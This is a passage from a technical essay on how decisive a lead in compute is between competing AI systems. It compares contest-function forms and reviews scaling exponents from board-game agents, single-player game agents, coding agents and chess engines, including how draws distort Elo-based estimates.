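These arguments are less persuasive for compute. An untrained network that plays at random will occasionally win a board game, so the ratio form is strictly wrong at zero compute, but this hardly matters for systems with substantial training. The argument about equal armies depends on counting effort in absolute units. If a developer counts compute in doublings, its chance of winning a ratio-form contest also rises fastest when it is level with its rival, whatever the value of r. The argument about peace may apply to a developer's decision to enter the race, but it is little help in predicting how two existing systems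 will fare against each other.

The main argument for the ratio form is that it remains plausible as compute grows. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treats better methods as multiplying the effective size of a model and its training data, and thus its effective compute. If a published discovery makes two developers each ten times as efficient, their odds don't change in a ratio-form contest. In a difference-form contest, odds of 2:1 become 1,024:1, although neither developer has gained on the other proportionally. If skill is approaching a maximum, the odds move towards even.

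Jia and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every contestant's effort leaves the odds unchanged in the difference form. Suppose two developers have 2 units and 1 unit of compute, and the larger has 2:1 odds of winning. If a government gave each of them ten more units, the odds would stay at 2:1 in the difference form but fall to 12:11 in the ratio form with r = 1. Such a gift seems more likely to nearly erase the lead, which again favours the ratio form.

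Economists also prefer the ratio form because it is easier to analyse, though that has no bearing on whether it is true. Hwang explains that, under the difference form, widely used models of conflict often have no stable outcome in which both sides exert effort.

Hwang tested the ratio and difference forms on 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, measuring each side's effort by its number of soldiers. He placed both forms in one family with an extra parameter, ρ. For every soldier the enemy adds, a side with twice as many soldiers must add 2^ρ to keep its odds the same. That is one soldier in the difference form, where ρ = 0, and two in the ratio form, where ρ = 1. The local exponent is proportional to effort raised to the power 1 − ρ.

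The best estimate of ρ was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with the ratio form and more than five standard errors from the difference form. With the ratio form, the exponent was 0.70, so an army twice the size of its enemy had odds of about 1.6:1. For the Second World War, Hwang had only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so he could not test the difference form. The exponent there was 3.4, so a side with twice the combat power had odds of nearly 11:1. The form that fit the older battles may also apply to other contests, but the exponent differs too much between the two sets of battles for us to infer its value for compute.

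### Matches that would tell the forms apart

Matches between systems with similar compute can't distinguish these possibilities, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short distance. The most useful data would come from matches between very unequal systems, repeated at several levels of compute.

Matches between three systems with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute are enough to test the form of luck. If luck is logistic, the largest system's odds against the smallest equal the product of the odds in the two matches where compute differs tenfold, however skill depends on compute. With the normal luck in the table above, each tenfold match has odds of about 12:1, which multiply to 147:1, but the largest system's odds against the smallest are about 470:1.

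Upsets in such a match are rare, so the test takes many games. If the odds at a doubling are already known, reliably distinguishing normal from logistic luck takes about 900 games at a hundredfold gap and nearly 3,000 at a tenfold gap.

Researchers could test the form of returns by keeping the compute ratio fixed and changing the absolute scale. They might match 2 units of compute against 1, then 200 against 100, then 20,000 against 10,000. Constant odds would support the ratio form. Rising odds would suggest linear or power-law returns, and falling odds would suggest saturation.

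Linear returns would be obvious almost immediately, but a small power would be much harder to detect. With θ = 0.1, as in the earlier table, the stronger system's chance of winning rises from 67% to 76% when both sides' compute grows a hundredfold, and detecting that change takes about 440 games at each scale. If compute grows only tenfold, the chance rises to 71%, and detecting the change takes more than 2,000 games at each scale. The systems must also differ only in compute, which is much easier to arrange with small game-playing agents than with commercial language models.

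## Experiments with game-playing agents trained on different amounts of compute

Three sets of experiments have compared game-playing agents trained on different amounts of compute. Within each set, the agents learned by the same method and differed mainly in neural network size and training length, so the slope of their ratings is close to a direct measurement of r. The estimates of r range from about 0.4 to 1.25.

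### Hex

The earliest experiment is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), in which Andy Jones used AlphaZero to train about 200 agents to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In AlphaZero, a neural network estimates who is winning and suggests promising moves. A search program uses both to look several moves ahead and choose the agent's move. The agent plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

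Hex suits this purpose because it can't end in a draw, so an agent's expected score is its chance of winning. Training on small boards also takes so little compute that agents can reach perfect play, which shows where the trend ends.

Jones looked at the highest rating any agent reached at each level of training compute. These ratings rise along a nearly straight line and then level off at perfect play. The line rises about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute (510 in the fitted formula), so r is about 1.25. An agent with twice its opponent's compute would have a 70% chance of winning (odds of 2.4:1), and an agent with ten times as much would have a 95% chance.

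Neumann and Gros note that the slope was the same for every board size. Agents need more compute to reach a given standard on a larger board, but this only shifts the line to the right. An agent with ten times its rival's compute therefore has the same odds of winning on a 5×5 board as on a 9×9 board, as long as both agents are on the straight part of the line. In Hex, at least, a compute lead was no more or less decisive when the task was harder.

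This slope is steeper than Jones's rule implies. Under that rule, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time, which makes r equal to 1, as shown earlier. The win rate at twice the compute differs only slightly, 67% versus 70%, but the difference in odds grows with the compute gap. A hundredfold lead gives odds of 100:1 if r is 1 and 316:1 if r is 1.25. The fitted slope draws on all the agents, so it's the better guide to r.

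In an appendix, Jones rated each agent only on its games against one top agent. This raised the slope to 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, which gives a third value of r, 1.5. The slope rose because weak agents lost to the top agent more heavily than the smaller gaps between agents implied, whereas Elo ratings require log-odds to add up along a chain of players. Luck with thinner tails than the logistic distribution, such as normally distributed luck, would have this effect. The best value of r for predicting a Hex match may therefore depend on how evenly matched the two agents are.

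### Why random draws give an exponent of 1

Jones suggests a toy model that would explain the two-thirds rule. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins.

If the first player draws n numbers and the second draws m, every draw is equally likely to be the best, as in Fullerton and McAfee's model of a search for ideas. The first player therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), which is Tullock's formula with r = 1.

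A short calculation shows why the choice of distribution makes no difference. If a single draw is below x with probability F(x), then the best of n draws is below x with probability F(x)^n. Writing u for F(x), the first player's chance of winning is

p = ∫₀¹ u^m · n u^(n−1) du = n/(n + m)

The result does not depend on the function F. The model also meets the assumptions of the general derivation exactly. On the scale g = −ln(−ln F(x)), the best of n draws has a Gumbel distribution with location ln n and scale 1, so skill is the logarithm of compute, and the slope a and the noise scale b are both 1. Because the luck has a Gumbel distribution, Tullock's formula also holds for more than two contestants.

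*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) proves the same result for AI agents that attempt a problem several times and submit their best attempt. If the attempts are independent, use equal compute and never tie in score, the agent gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. The paper uses this as a baseline. An agent that gains more than 400 points is benefiting from its earlier work, and one that gains less would do better to start afresh.

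Hex agents did a little better than this baseline, at 500 points. The comparison is loose because a stronger Hex agent can still lose a game, whereas in a contest of best attempts the higher score always wins and luck only affects how good a solution each side finds. AlphaZero also builds on what it has already learned instead of making independent attempts. The toy model shows that very few assumptions are needed to produce r = 1, but it can't explain why Hex has an exponent of 1.25.

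The toy model fits some contests between language models more literally. Liu and colleagues tested four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 14 open-ended problems such as writing fast code for graphics chips. Each session ran to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than 400 in the pooled results. For several agents, the local exponent for run-time compute therefore fell from above 1 to below 1.

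They suggest this happens because an agent commits early to one approach and finds it hard to abandon. They prove a result for a simple model in which each session picks an approach at random, then spends all its compute on random attempts within it. As budgets grow, the win rate of a session with ten times its rival's compute falls toward one half, because the luck of the initial choice never averages out. The local exponent therefore falls toward zero, even though neither side has reached a ceiling.

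Spreading compute over several approaches restores some of the advantage. On one problem, which involved packing shapes, the best result of three parallel sessions was rated 264 points higher than one long session with the same total of 100 million tokens, which implies odds of 4.6:1 in its favor. A compute lead may therefore be more decisive if the leader uses it to try more approaches than if it pursues one further.

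Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a player's Bradley–Terry strength as its number of tickets in a lottery that decides the game. Ten times the compute gives a player ten times as many tickets in the random-draw model and about 18 times as many in Hex. Fogelson and colleagues point out that strength can grow without limit in a game without draws, while the chance of beating any fixed opponent can only approach 100%. For example, even a chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. If one developer's compute keeps growing faster than another's, its odds against that rival can keep rising long after both developers' systems beat every human.

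### Trading training compute for run-time compute

An AlphaZero agent can also play better without further training, by searching more positions before each move. Jones found that an agent with ten times the training compute could match another agent's rating with about one-fifteenth of the run-time compute. This trade-off holds until the agent searches only one position per move, which is the minimum.

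This exchange rate implies that run-time compute was slightly less decisive than training compute. A 15-fold increase is 1.18 tenfold increases on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold increase in run-time compute was worth about 85% as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. The exponent for run-time compute was therefore about 0.85 times the exponent for training compute over the range where this exchange rate held. Fogelson and colleagues also note that the gains from longer search eventually ran out.

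*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a single trained network was rated 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. If playing without search counts as one search, its rating rose by an average of about 320 points per tenfold increase in search, or an exponent of about 0.8. This figure is rough because draws make chess ratings harder to interpret than Hex ratings.

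Language models seem to allow a similar trade. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while one trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, close to the figure for Hex. (The paper gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, which doesn't match its token counts.) If the model with less training was also smaller, it needed less than 14 times the run-time compute, because each of its tokens took fewer operations.

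A contestant with less training compute can therefore match a rival by giving its system more time to compute, if the rules allow it. Training happens once, but the extra computation is needed for every move or answer. A developer with a tenth of its rival's training compute might match the rival in a short contest but struggle to serve millions of users at the same standard.

### Connect Four and Pentago

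Neumann and Gros repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles and try to line up five, and they end each turn by rotating one quarter of the board. The games are quite different to search because a player has at most seven moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago.

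They trained AlphaZero agents with networks of many sizes and repeated each training run six times from different random starting points. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents, including agents saved at different stages of training. They deliberately kept most of the default settings from a public version of AlphaZero.

The best agents at each level of compute again followed a straight line until they approached perfect play. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute would have a 59% chance of winning, and one with ten times as much would have a 78% chance, compared with 70% and 95% in Hex.

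The study also reports exponents for network size, of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. These come from agents that trained for so long that more training would have helped little. They are higher than the compute exponents because making good use of a larger network also takes more training. Neumann and Gros derive the relation between the two. Strength grows as N^0.88 with the number of network parameters N, and as C^0.55 with compute C when the network has the best size for the budget. The two can agree only if the best size grows as

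N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.625

Their agents followed this prediction closely. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make its network about four times larger and use the rest for more training. A network ten times larger calls for about 40 times the compute, so using the size exponent in place of the compute exponent would overstate r by 60%.

Two checks suggest that the slopes don't depend on how the researchers chose or rated their agents. Averaging the six runs at each network size, instead of taking the best agents from any run, barely changed the compute exponent. For Connect Four, the researchers also created a set of opponents by weakening a perfect player by different amounts. When they rated the AlphaZero agents only through games involving these opponents, the size exponent was almost the same, so the original result did not arise from AlphaZero agents sharing the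 same habits of play.

A more serious complication is that the larger agents also used more run-time compute, because every agent searched for 300 steps per move and each step takes more operations in a larger network. When Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents equal run-time compute, ratings still rose with network size at first, but the trend broke down for the larger networks. With a large run-time budget, a power law held for all but the largest agents, but its exponent was much smaller than 0.88. Part of the apparent gain from training a larger network therefore came from using more compute during the match. The compute exponent of 0.55 would probably also fall if every agent had the same run-time budget.

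It isn't clear why the exponent is so much lower than in Hex. Neumann and Gros suggest two possible reasons:

- The games are of different types. Because the slope in Hex was the same on every board, a difference in the size of the games is unlikely to be enough on its own.

- The networks have different shapes. Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros made them only wider. If extra depth helps, their larger agents fell further short of what their compute could have achieved.

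The default settings may also have contributed. Neumann and Gros warn that tuning could change their exponents, much as later researchers corrected the first scaling laws for language models by adjusting how the learning rate changed during training. Neumann and Gros consider the straight lines more important than their slopes. Another difference is that Connect Four and Pentago allow draws and Hex doesn't.

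In a third game, Oware, in which players move seeds around a row of pits and capture them, the compute exponent was only 0.37. At that exponent, an agent with ten times its opponent's compute would win 70% of the time. However, Neumann and Gros had little confidence in the exponent, because the training runs were too short for the agents to finish learning and the largest networks played worse than smaller ones.

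### When larger agents play worse

Inverse scaling occurs when a system gets worse as its resources grow. In their first study, Neumann and Gros suspected that inverse scaling in Oware came from the form of the input. The network received the number of seeds in each pit, rather than the yes-or-no grid that describes a Connect Four board. They had seen the same failure in another game with numerical inputs, where they fixed it by letting a new version of the network generate training games only after it had beaten the old one.

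In their later study, Neumann and Gros found inverse scaling in Checkers too and looked for its cause in the games themselves. Larger networks became better at judging late positions but worse at judging early ones. In Oware and Checkers, players capture pieces until few are left, so games that began very differently often reach the same few endings. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up, and endings vary much more.

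The frequency of a position matters because the networks tended to learn common positions first. A small network can learn the common openings but not much else, while a large one can also learn the endings. The problem is that the large network lost some of its accuracy on openings. In the largest Oware network, errors on late positions fell throughout training, but errors on early positions fell at first, then leveled off, and finally rose.

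Neumann and Gros propose that this happens because the same opening leads to different results as the agents improve, so the network has to relearn how to assess it. The result of a late position is almost settled, so what the network has learned about it stays correct. A large network can then get stuck assessing endings well and openings poorly. Accuracy on endings is less useful than accuracy on openings, because a search can find the right move in a simple ending without much help from the network. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and they note that simply removing late positions from the training data doesn't solve the problem.

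Inverse scaling hardly affects the compute exponent for Oware, because that exponent describes the best agents at each budget, which never included the large networks that failed. Using this exponent in effect assumes that a developer whose large network performs poorly can use a smaller one instead. A developer can do this in Oware, where training an agent takes little compute. It would be much harder for a developer that had used most of its compute on a single large network before discovering the problem.

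### How randomness in play changes the exponent

The exponent also depends on how much randomness the researchers build into the matches. If an AlphaZero agent always played the move it searched most, two agents would play the same game every time they met. Researchers therefore let agents choose among moves with a probability proportional to

(number of times the search tried the move)^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose the search tried one move 200 times and another 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the agent is twice as likely to play the first move as the second. At 0.25, it is 16 times as likely, and as T approaches zero it always plays the first.

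Neumann and Gros held matches between Connect Four agents at different temperatures. Higher temperatures gave a smaller exponent for network size. Above a temperature of about 0.5, this is because agents choose bad moves more often, so a strong agent loses some of its advantage. Below 0.5, the chance of playing one of the best moves hardly changed, but the exponent continued to vary. The researchers attribute this variation to the positions the agents reached. At the lowest temperatures, agents repeated the same popular lines of play, which made up 75% to 90% of all positions reached.

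The temperature in their first study was 0.25, which kept repeated games to about 5% or less. Another temperature would have given a different size exponent for the same networks and training, so r depends on the contest as well as on the contestants. The researchers chose part of the noise in these board games between AI agents, and there is no reason for it to match the luck in a race between developers.

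### Single-player games

In the most recent study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extended the method to games without an opponent. They trained agents at Google DeepMind on Starpilot, a spaceship shooting game, and Craftax, a survival and exploration game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through a dungeon. Both games generate new levels automatically. The agents learned with A2C, a method in which one part of a network chooses actions and another estimates how well the agent is doing. Unlike AlphaZero, A2C does not use search.

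The researchers simulated matches to get Elo ratings. They set aside 1,024 levels and had every agent play them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won that level, and equal scores counted as half a win each. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

Luck works differently in these matches than in a board game. The agents never play each other directly, so neither can exploit the other's weaknesses. Both play the same levels, so a level that is hard for everyone doesn't favor either agent. Scoring them on different levels would add noise and lower r. The margin of victory doesn't count, so an agent that is slightly better on nearly every level will have a very high rating.

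For each compute budget, Zheng and colleagues trained agents of several sizes, ten times each. They fitted a curve to the ratings to estimate the best size and the rating it would reach. Across budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 operations, the estimated best rating rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which gives exponents of about 0.60 and 0.56.

Earlier studies mostly fitted a line to the ratings of the agents they had. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the line could predict the ratings of agents trained with more compute. At 10^18 operations, the forecast was 41 Elo points too high for Starpilot and 45 too low for Craftax. At 10^19, it was too high for both, by 80 points for Starpilot and 81 for Craftax. With an error of that size, an agent as strong as the forecast would beat the real one about 61% of the time.

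An error of 80 points is large compared with the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute, though small beside a rating of 1,300 or 2,200. Between 10^18 and 10^19 operations, agents sized by the researchers' formula gained 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax. Those gains imply local exponents of 0.52 and 0.31. The exponent fell steeply in Craftax even though the largest agent earned only 54% of the maximum score, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the fall.

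This may be because the returns to compute are shrinking, in which case r would be even lower for larger agents. It may also be because the researchers chose worse settings for the largest runs, since they had to extrapolate those settings from much smaller ones. One further tenfold increase in compute isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, particularly as the Craftax agents had done better than forecast at 10^18.

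Inverse scaling also appeared briefly in Craftax. The larger of two networks was better at 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues believe that the agents were changing strategy, from fighting enemies, which is easy to learn, to finding the entrance to the dungeon, which earns more reward. While the agents switched, they gave up fighting, so they didn't need a larger network to hold both skills. The smaller network had an advantage because it could practice more with the same compute.

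The overall trend hides this reversal, and the researchers left out the budget of 10^14 when they fitted some of their formulas for Craftax. They conclude that a reliable scaling law may not exist for every game. Reversals like this matter for judging how decisive compute is, because an exponent measured over a wide range can have the wrong sign for two contestants whose systems are close together and in the middle of one.

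Ratings were still much more predictable than scores. A straight line through the average score fitted poorly in Craftax and gave a very bad forecast. The points a game awards for each achievement are arbitrary, whereas a rating depends only on which agent did better.

### Comparing the exponents

The table gives the exponent for training compute in each game. The percentages assume that there are no draws and that both agents are well short of perfect play.

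| Game | Training method | Elo points per tenfold | r | Chance of winning with 2x compute | With 10x compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | AlphaZero | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |
| Starpilot | A2C | 241 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | A2C | 224 | 0.56 | 60% | 78% |
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Pentago | AlphaZero | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | AlphaZero | 148 | 0.37 | 56% | 70% |

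For a 90% chance of winning, an agent would need about 6 times its opponent's compute in Hex, 54 times in Connect Four and 380 times in Oware. Four of the six exponents lie between 0.55 and 0.60, but they aren't four independent results, because Connect Four and Pentago share code, settings and temperature, and Starpilot and Craftax share a research team and a training method. The two pairs may also agree by coincidence, since luck affects a board game and a simulated match so differently.

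Within each study, every agent learned by the same method. This makes the effect of compute easy to isolate, but it also means that none of the studies tested rivals that use different methods. Compute may be less decisive between such rivals, for the reason given earlier about shared luck, and a better method could outweigh a severalfold lead in compute.

The exponents also describe the best agents for each budget. The researchers trained many agents and worked out afterwards which network size was best. A developer may be able to afford only one run at its largest scale, so it has to choose the network size and settings beforehand. Whether that run succeeds depends on luck as well as compute, but luck has little effect on ratings that leave out failed runs. Accounting for it would probably lower r.

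Finally, the tasks are small. The largest agents took about 10^19 operations to train, a millionth of the compute used for the stronger language model in the science-question comparison. Their games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago the agents came close to perfect play. It's unclear from the straight lines whether the same exponents would hold with a million times more compute, and the forecasts for Starpilot and Craftax had already become less accurate after a 100-fold increase.

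## Draws and perfect play in computer chess

Chess engines provide the longest record of how playing strength grows with compute. For decades, testers have given engines more time per move and measured how many Elo points they gain. The program stays the same, so these tests measure the exponent for run-time compute, not training compute.

How decisive compute appears to be in computer chess depends heavily on how draws are treated. Most games between the strongest engines now end in draws, and Elo ratings count a draw as half a win. With draws counted this way, compute appears to have become much less decisive as engines have improved.

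### Elo points per doubling of thinking time

The old rule of thumb was that doubling an engine's thinking time adds about 70 Elo points. This makes r about 0.58, so an engine with twice its opponent's time would have an expected score of 60%.

Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the engine Komodo, describes a test of the rule in the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*. Each version of Komodo came in two forms that played identically, except that one ran almost exactly twice as fast. In games of 40 moves in 40 minutes, the faster form was rated 71 points higher on average. The gap stayed between 62 and 82 points while Komodo's rating rose from about 2900 to 3150. In games played ten times as fast, the gap was about 90 points.

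An older match in Stockfish's *Useful data*, the project's collection of test results, also fits the rule. Stockfish with eight minutes per game beat Stockfish with one minute by 218 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Using eight processors in parallel for one minute gained only 179 points, because the processors partly duplicate each other's work. The value of extra compute therefore depends on whether an engine uses it in sequence or in parallel.

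Longer series show that the gain from each doubling shrinks as thinking time grows. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum user tested Komodo 9.3 against itself over eight successive doublings. The first doubling added 144 Elo points and the last added 51, so the local exponent fell from 1.20 to 0.42.

The gain also shrinks as engines improve. In 2021, the engine programmer Ed Schröder matched 11 engines against copies of themselves that had twice the time, and reported the results on rebel13.nl. The table shows four of the engines, with the draw rate in brackets. The ratings are approximate, and the times are averages per move.

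| Engine | Rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 (84%) | +35 (83%) | +15 (88%) | +24 (89%) |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 (65%) | +81 (70%) | +74 (68%) | +54 (76%) |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | +112 (58%) | +98 (57%) | +87 (64%) | +64 (69%) |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 (39%) | +114 (38%) | +124 (36%) | +112 (44%) |

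Fruit's exponent is about 1 at every speed, the same as in a raffle. Stockfish 14's is about 0.3 for the first two doublings and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the last two. The forum user Uri Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) that top engines gain "almost 0 elo points" from a doubling. That understates the gain in fast games, but the Stockfish project's newer measurements, described below, include a doubling that added only 12 points.

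### A small Elo gap with 99:1 odds

Suppose the stronger of two engines wins 9.9% of games, draws 90% and loses 0.1%. Its score is 9.9% plus half of 90%, or 54.9%, which corresponds to a lead of 34 Elo points. In games with a winner, its odds of winning are 99:1. If it had twice its opponent's compute, the exponent would be 0.28 when calculated from the score and 6.6 when calculated only from games with a winner.

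The example comes from *Elo points gain from doubling time* by the chess programmer H. G. Muller, who compares it with a match in which the stronger engine wins 10.9% of games, draws 88% and loses 1.1%. Both matches have the same score and Elo gap, but in the second the stronger engine wins only 9.9 games for each one it loses. Muller argues that the weaker engine is about ten times as likely to win a ten-game match in the second case, so the same Elo gap can describe very different contests.

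Another programmer, Sven Schüle, objected that the two cases differ in only 20 games out of 1,000 and that comparing wins with losses is artificial when nearly every game is a draw. Muller's arithmetic is right. The weaker engine's chance of winning a ten-game match is 0.4% in the first case and 3.9% in the second. But Schüle has a point about measurement, because the first engine would lose only one game in 1,000 on average, and losing two by chance would halve its estimated odds.

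The two exponents have a simple relationship when the contestants are nearly equal. The stronger side's score exceeds 50% by half the difference between its chances of winning and losing, and draws reduce that difference. If a share d of games end in draws, then

score-based exponent ≈ (1 − d) × decisive-game exponent

With 80% draws, ratings show only a fifth of the decisive-game exponent. With 95% draws, they show a twentieth.

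### Two models of ties

Recovering r from games with draws requires a model of when draws happen. The two standard models extend the Bradley–Terry model, and *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) explains that both add a parameter for how readily games end in draws.

Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a draw as a third outcome with a strength of its own. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, gives its formulas. If the players' Bradley–Terry strengths are s1 and s2, then

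P(player 1 wins) = s1 / (s1 + s2 + ν√(s1s2))

P(draw) = ν√(s1s2) / (s1 + s2 + ν√(s1s2))

The parameter ν sets the draw rate, which is ν/(2 + ν) between equal players. The ratio of player 1's chance of winning to player 2's equals the ratio of their strengths, s1/s2, whatever the value of ν. If strength is proportional to C^r, the win-to-loss odds are therefore (C1/C2)^r, as in Tullock's contest.

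The expected score behaves differently. Writing R for (C1/C2)^r, the odds implied by the score are

E/(1 − E) = (R + (ν/2)√R) / (1 + (ν/2)√R)

As ν grows, this approaches 1, so the expected score approaches 50% even though the win-to-loss odds have not changed. The table shows the effect for r = 2.

| Draws between equals | Win-to-loss odds with 2x compute | Score with 2x compute | Elo lead with 2x compute | Apparent r with 2x compute | Score with 10x compute |
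|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4:1 | 80% | 241 | 2.00 | 99% |
| 50% | 4:1 | 67% | 120 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 80% | 4:1 | 57% | 50 | 0.42 | 77% |
| 95% | 4:1 | 52% | 13 | 0.11 | 60% |

When ν is 2, half of the games between equals end in draws and the formula simplifies to √R. The score then follows an ordinary Elo curve with half the true exponent. *FIFA ranking* (2022) also contains this relationship. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that applying the usual Elo formula to games with draws implicitly uses this version of Davidson's model, whatever the actual draw rate.

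Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, instead treats a draw as a near miss. A player wins only by outperforming the opponent by some minimum margin. With logistic luck, this gives

P(player 1 wins) = s1 / (s1 + θs2)

P(player 2 wins) = s2 / (s2 + θs1)

where θ is at least 1 and a larger θ means a wider margin. The remaining games are draws. In this model, draws make the win-to-loss odds more lopsided, because the weaker player needs exceptional luck to win by the full margin. Between nearly equal players, the decisive-game exponent is r(1 + d), which approaches 2r when almost every game is a draw. The score-based exponent is r(1 − d²).

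The same results can therefore imply values of r that differ by a factor of almost two. For Schröder's matches at one second against two seconds, the table compares the exponent calculated from the Elo gain with the exponents that reproduce the observed wins and losses under each model.

| Engine | Draws | Wins per loss | r by score | r under Davidson | r under Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
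| Stockfish 14 | 84% | 5.2 | 0.32 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 76% | 4.1 | 0.43 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Stockfish 11 | 65% | 6.1 | 0.73 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Clover 2.4 | 58% | 7.5 | 0.93 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 46% | 4.4 | 1.00 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 39% | 3.6 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Measured by score, compute was three times as decisive for Fruit as for Stockfish 14, but both tie models remove this difference. Across all 11 engines, the side with more time won between 3.5 and 7.5 games for each one it lost, and this ratio didn't decline with engine strength. The figures for individual engines are imprecise because the side with more time rarely lost. Stockfish 14 lost only about 25 games in 1,000 with more time, so a 95% interval for its exponent under Davidson's model runs from about 1.8 to 3.0.

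Data on the engine Gaviota suggest that some of the decline is real. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports matches in which one side examined twice as many positions per move as the other. As the number the weaker side examined rose from 2,000 to 128,000, the gain from doubling fell from 194 Elo points to 124. When draws are excluded, the gain fell only from 265 to 245. Under Davidson's model, r therefore fell by 8%, from 2.2 to 2.0. Under Rao and Kupper's, it fell by about a fifth, from 1.7 to 1.4.

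### Draws that become more common with skill

In both models, the draw rate depends only on the ratio of the players' strengths. If two engines each became ten times as strong, they would draw as often as before. But Glickman examined 19,453 games between chess masters and found that, for a given rating difference, the chance of a draw rose with the players' average rating.

The trend is strongest in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and most top players consult engines. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, Glickman (2025) reports that about 95% of games between top players end in draws. In nearly 150,000 games with a 50-point rating gap, the log-odds of a draw rose almost linearly with the players' average rating, then began to level off at the highest ratings. Ratings had stagnated because draws changed them so little.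 The sport's governing body adopted a new rating system from Glickman in 2023.

Glickman's model replaces Davidson's fixed ν with a term that grows with the players' average strength. The win-to-loss odds are still s1/s2, apart from an adjustment for who plays White. If strength is a power of compute, the odds of a draw between equals also grow as a power of compute. If a developer always had twice its rival's compute, its win-to-loss odds would stay the same as both scaled up, but its expected score would approach 50%. A contest can therefore have the ratio form among decisive games and still have saturating returns in points.

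### How testers correct for draws

Engine developers need to detect small improvements, and draws make this slow. Muller suggested changing the starting position. In the normal position, neither side is close to winning, so an engine can make several small mistakes and still draw. If games start near the border between a win and a draw, small differences in skill decide more of them.

The Stockfish project now does this with collections of openings that give one side a clear advantage. Two engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so neither benefits overall. The project's testing system, described in Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, analyzes the results in pairs. It sets its test targets in normalized Elo, which measures an engine's advantage relative to the random variation in results, so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate or the choice of openings.

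To compare engines across different openings, the project uses a related measure, normalized game-pair Elo:

100 × log10[(2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½)]

Tied pairs don't count, whether they consist of two draws or one win each. A score of 100 means 10:1 odds among the remaining pairs, counting a pair twice if one engine wins both games.

The Stockfish project used the game-pair measure to compare version 17 with version 14. With 60 seconds each and balanced openings, version 17 won 13,475 pairs, lost 131 and tied 22,234. The ordinary Elo gap was 72 points, or a 60% score, but the game-pair measure was 205 points, or odds of 112:1.

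The project then gave version 14 up to eight times as much time, while version 17's stayed the same. The table shows how much of the gap version 14 closed, on average, with each of the three doublings.

| Openings | Version 17's time per game | Elo per doubling | Game-pair Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 seconds | 41 | 64 |
| Balanced | 60 seconds | 21 | 52 |
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 61 | 67 |
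| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 39 | 57 |

The gain in ordinary Elo depends heavily on the choice of openings, and with balanced openings it halves when the games are six times as long. The gain in game-pair Elo depends much less on the openings and falls by only 15% to 19% in the longer games. In the longer balanced games, version 14's last doubling added only 12 points of ordinary Elo, but it added as much game-pair Elo as the earlier doublings. Draws therefore caused most of the decline in the ordinary Elo gain.

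A gain of 52 game-pair points per doubling corresponds to an exponent of about 1.7. This isn't directly comparable with an exponent for single games, because a pair of games averages out some luck and removes the advantage of the opening. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at the size of any one exponent.

Time odds, which give one engine more time than the other, let us compare engines without choosing a rating formula. The Stockfish project estimates that version 14 needs about six times as long as version 17 to match it in the fast games, and 16 times as long in the slower ones. These ratios don't depend on the value of a draw, since the engines are level when they win equally often. They also show that better methods don't always multiply effective compute by a fixed amount, because version 17's methods were worth more in the slower games.

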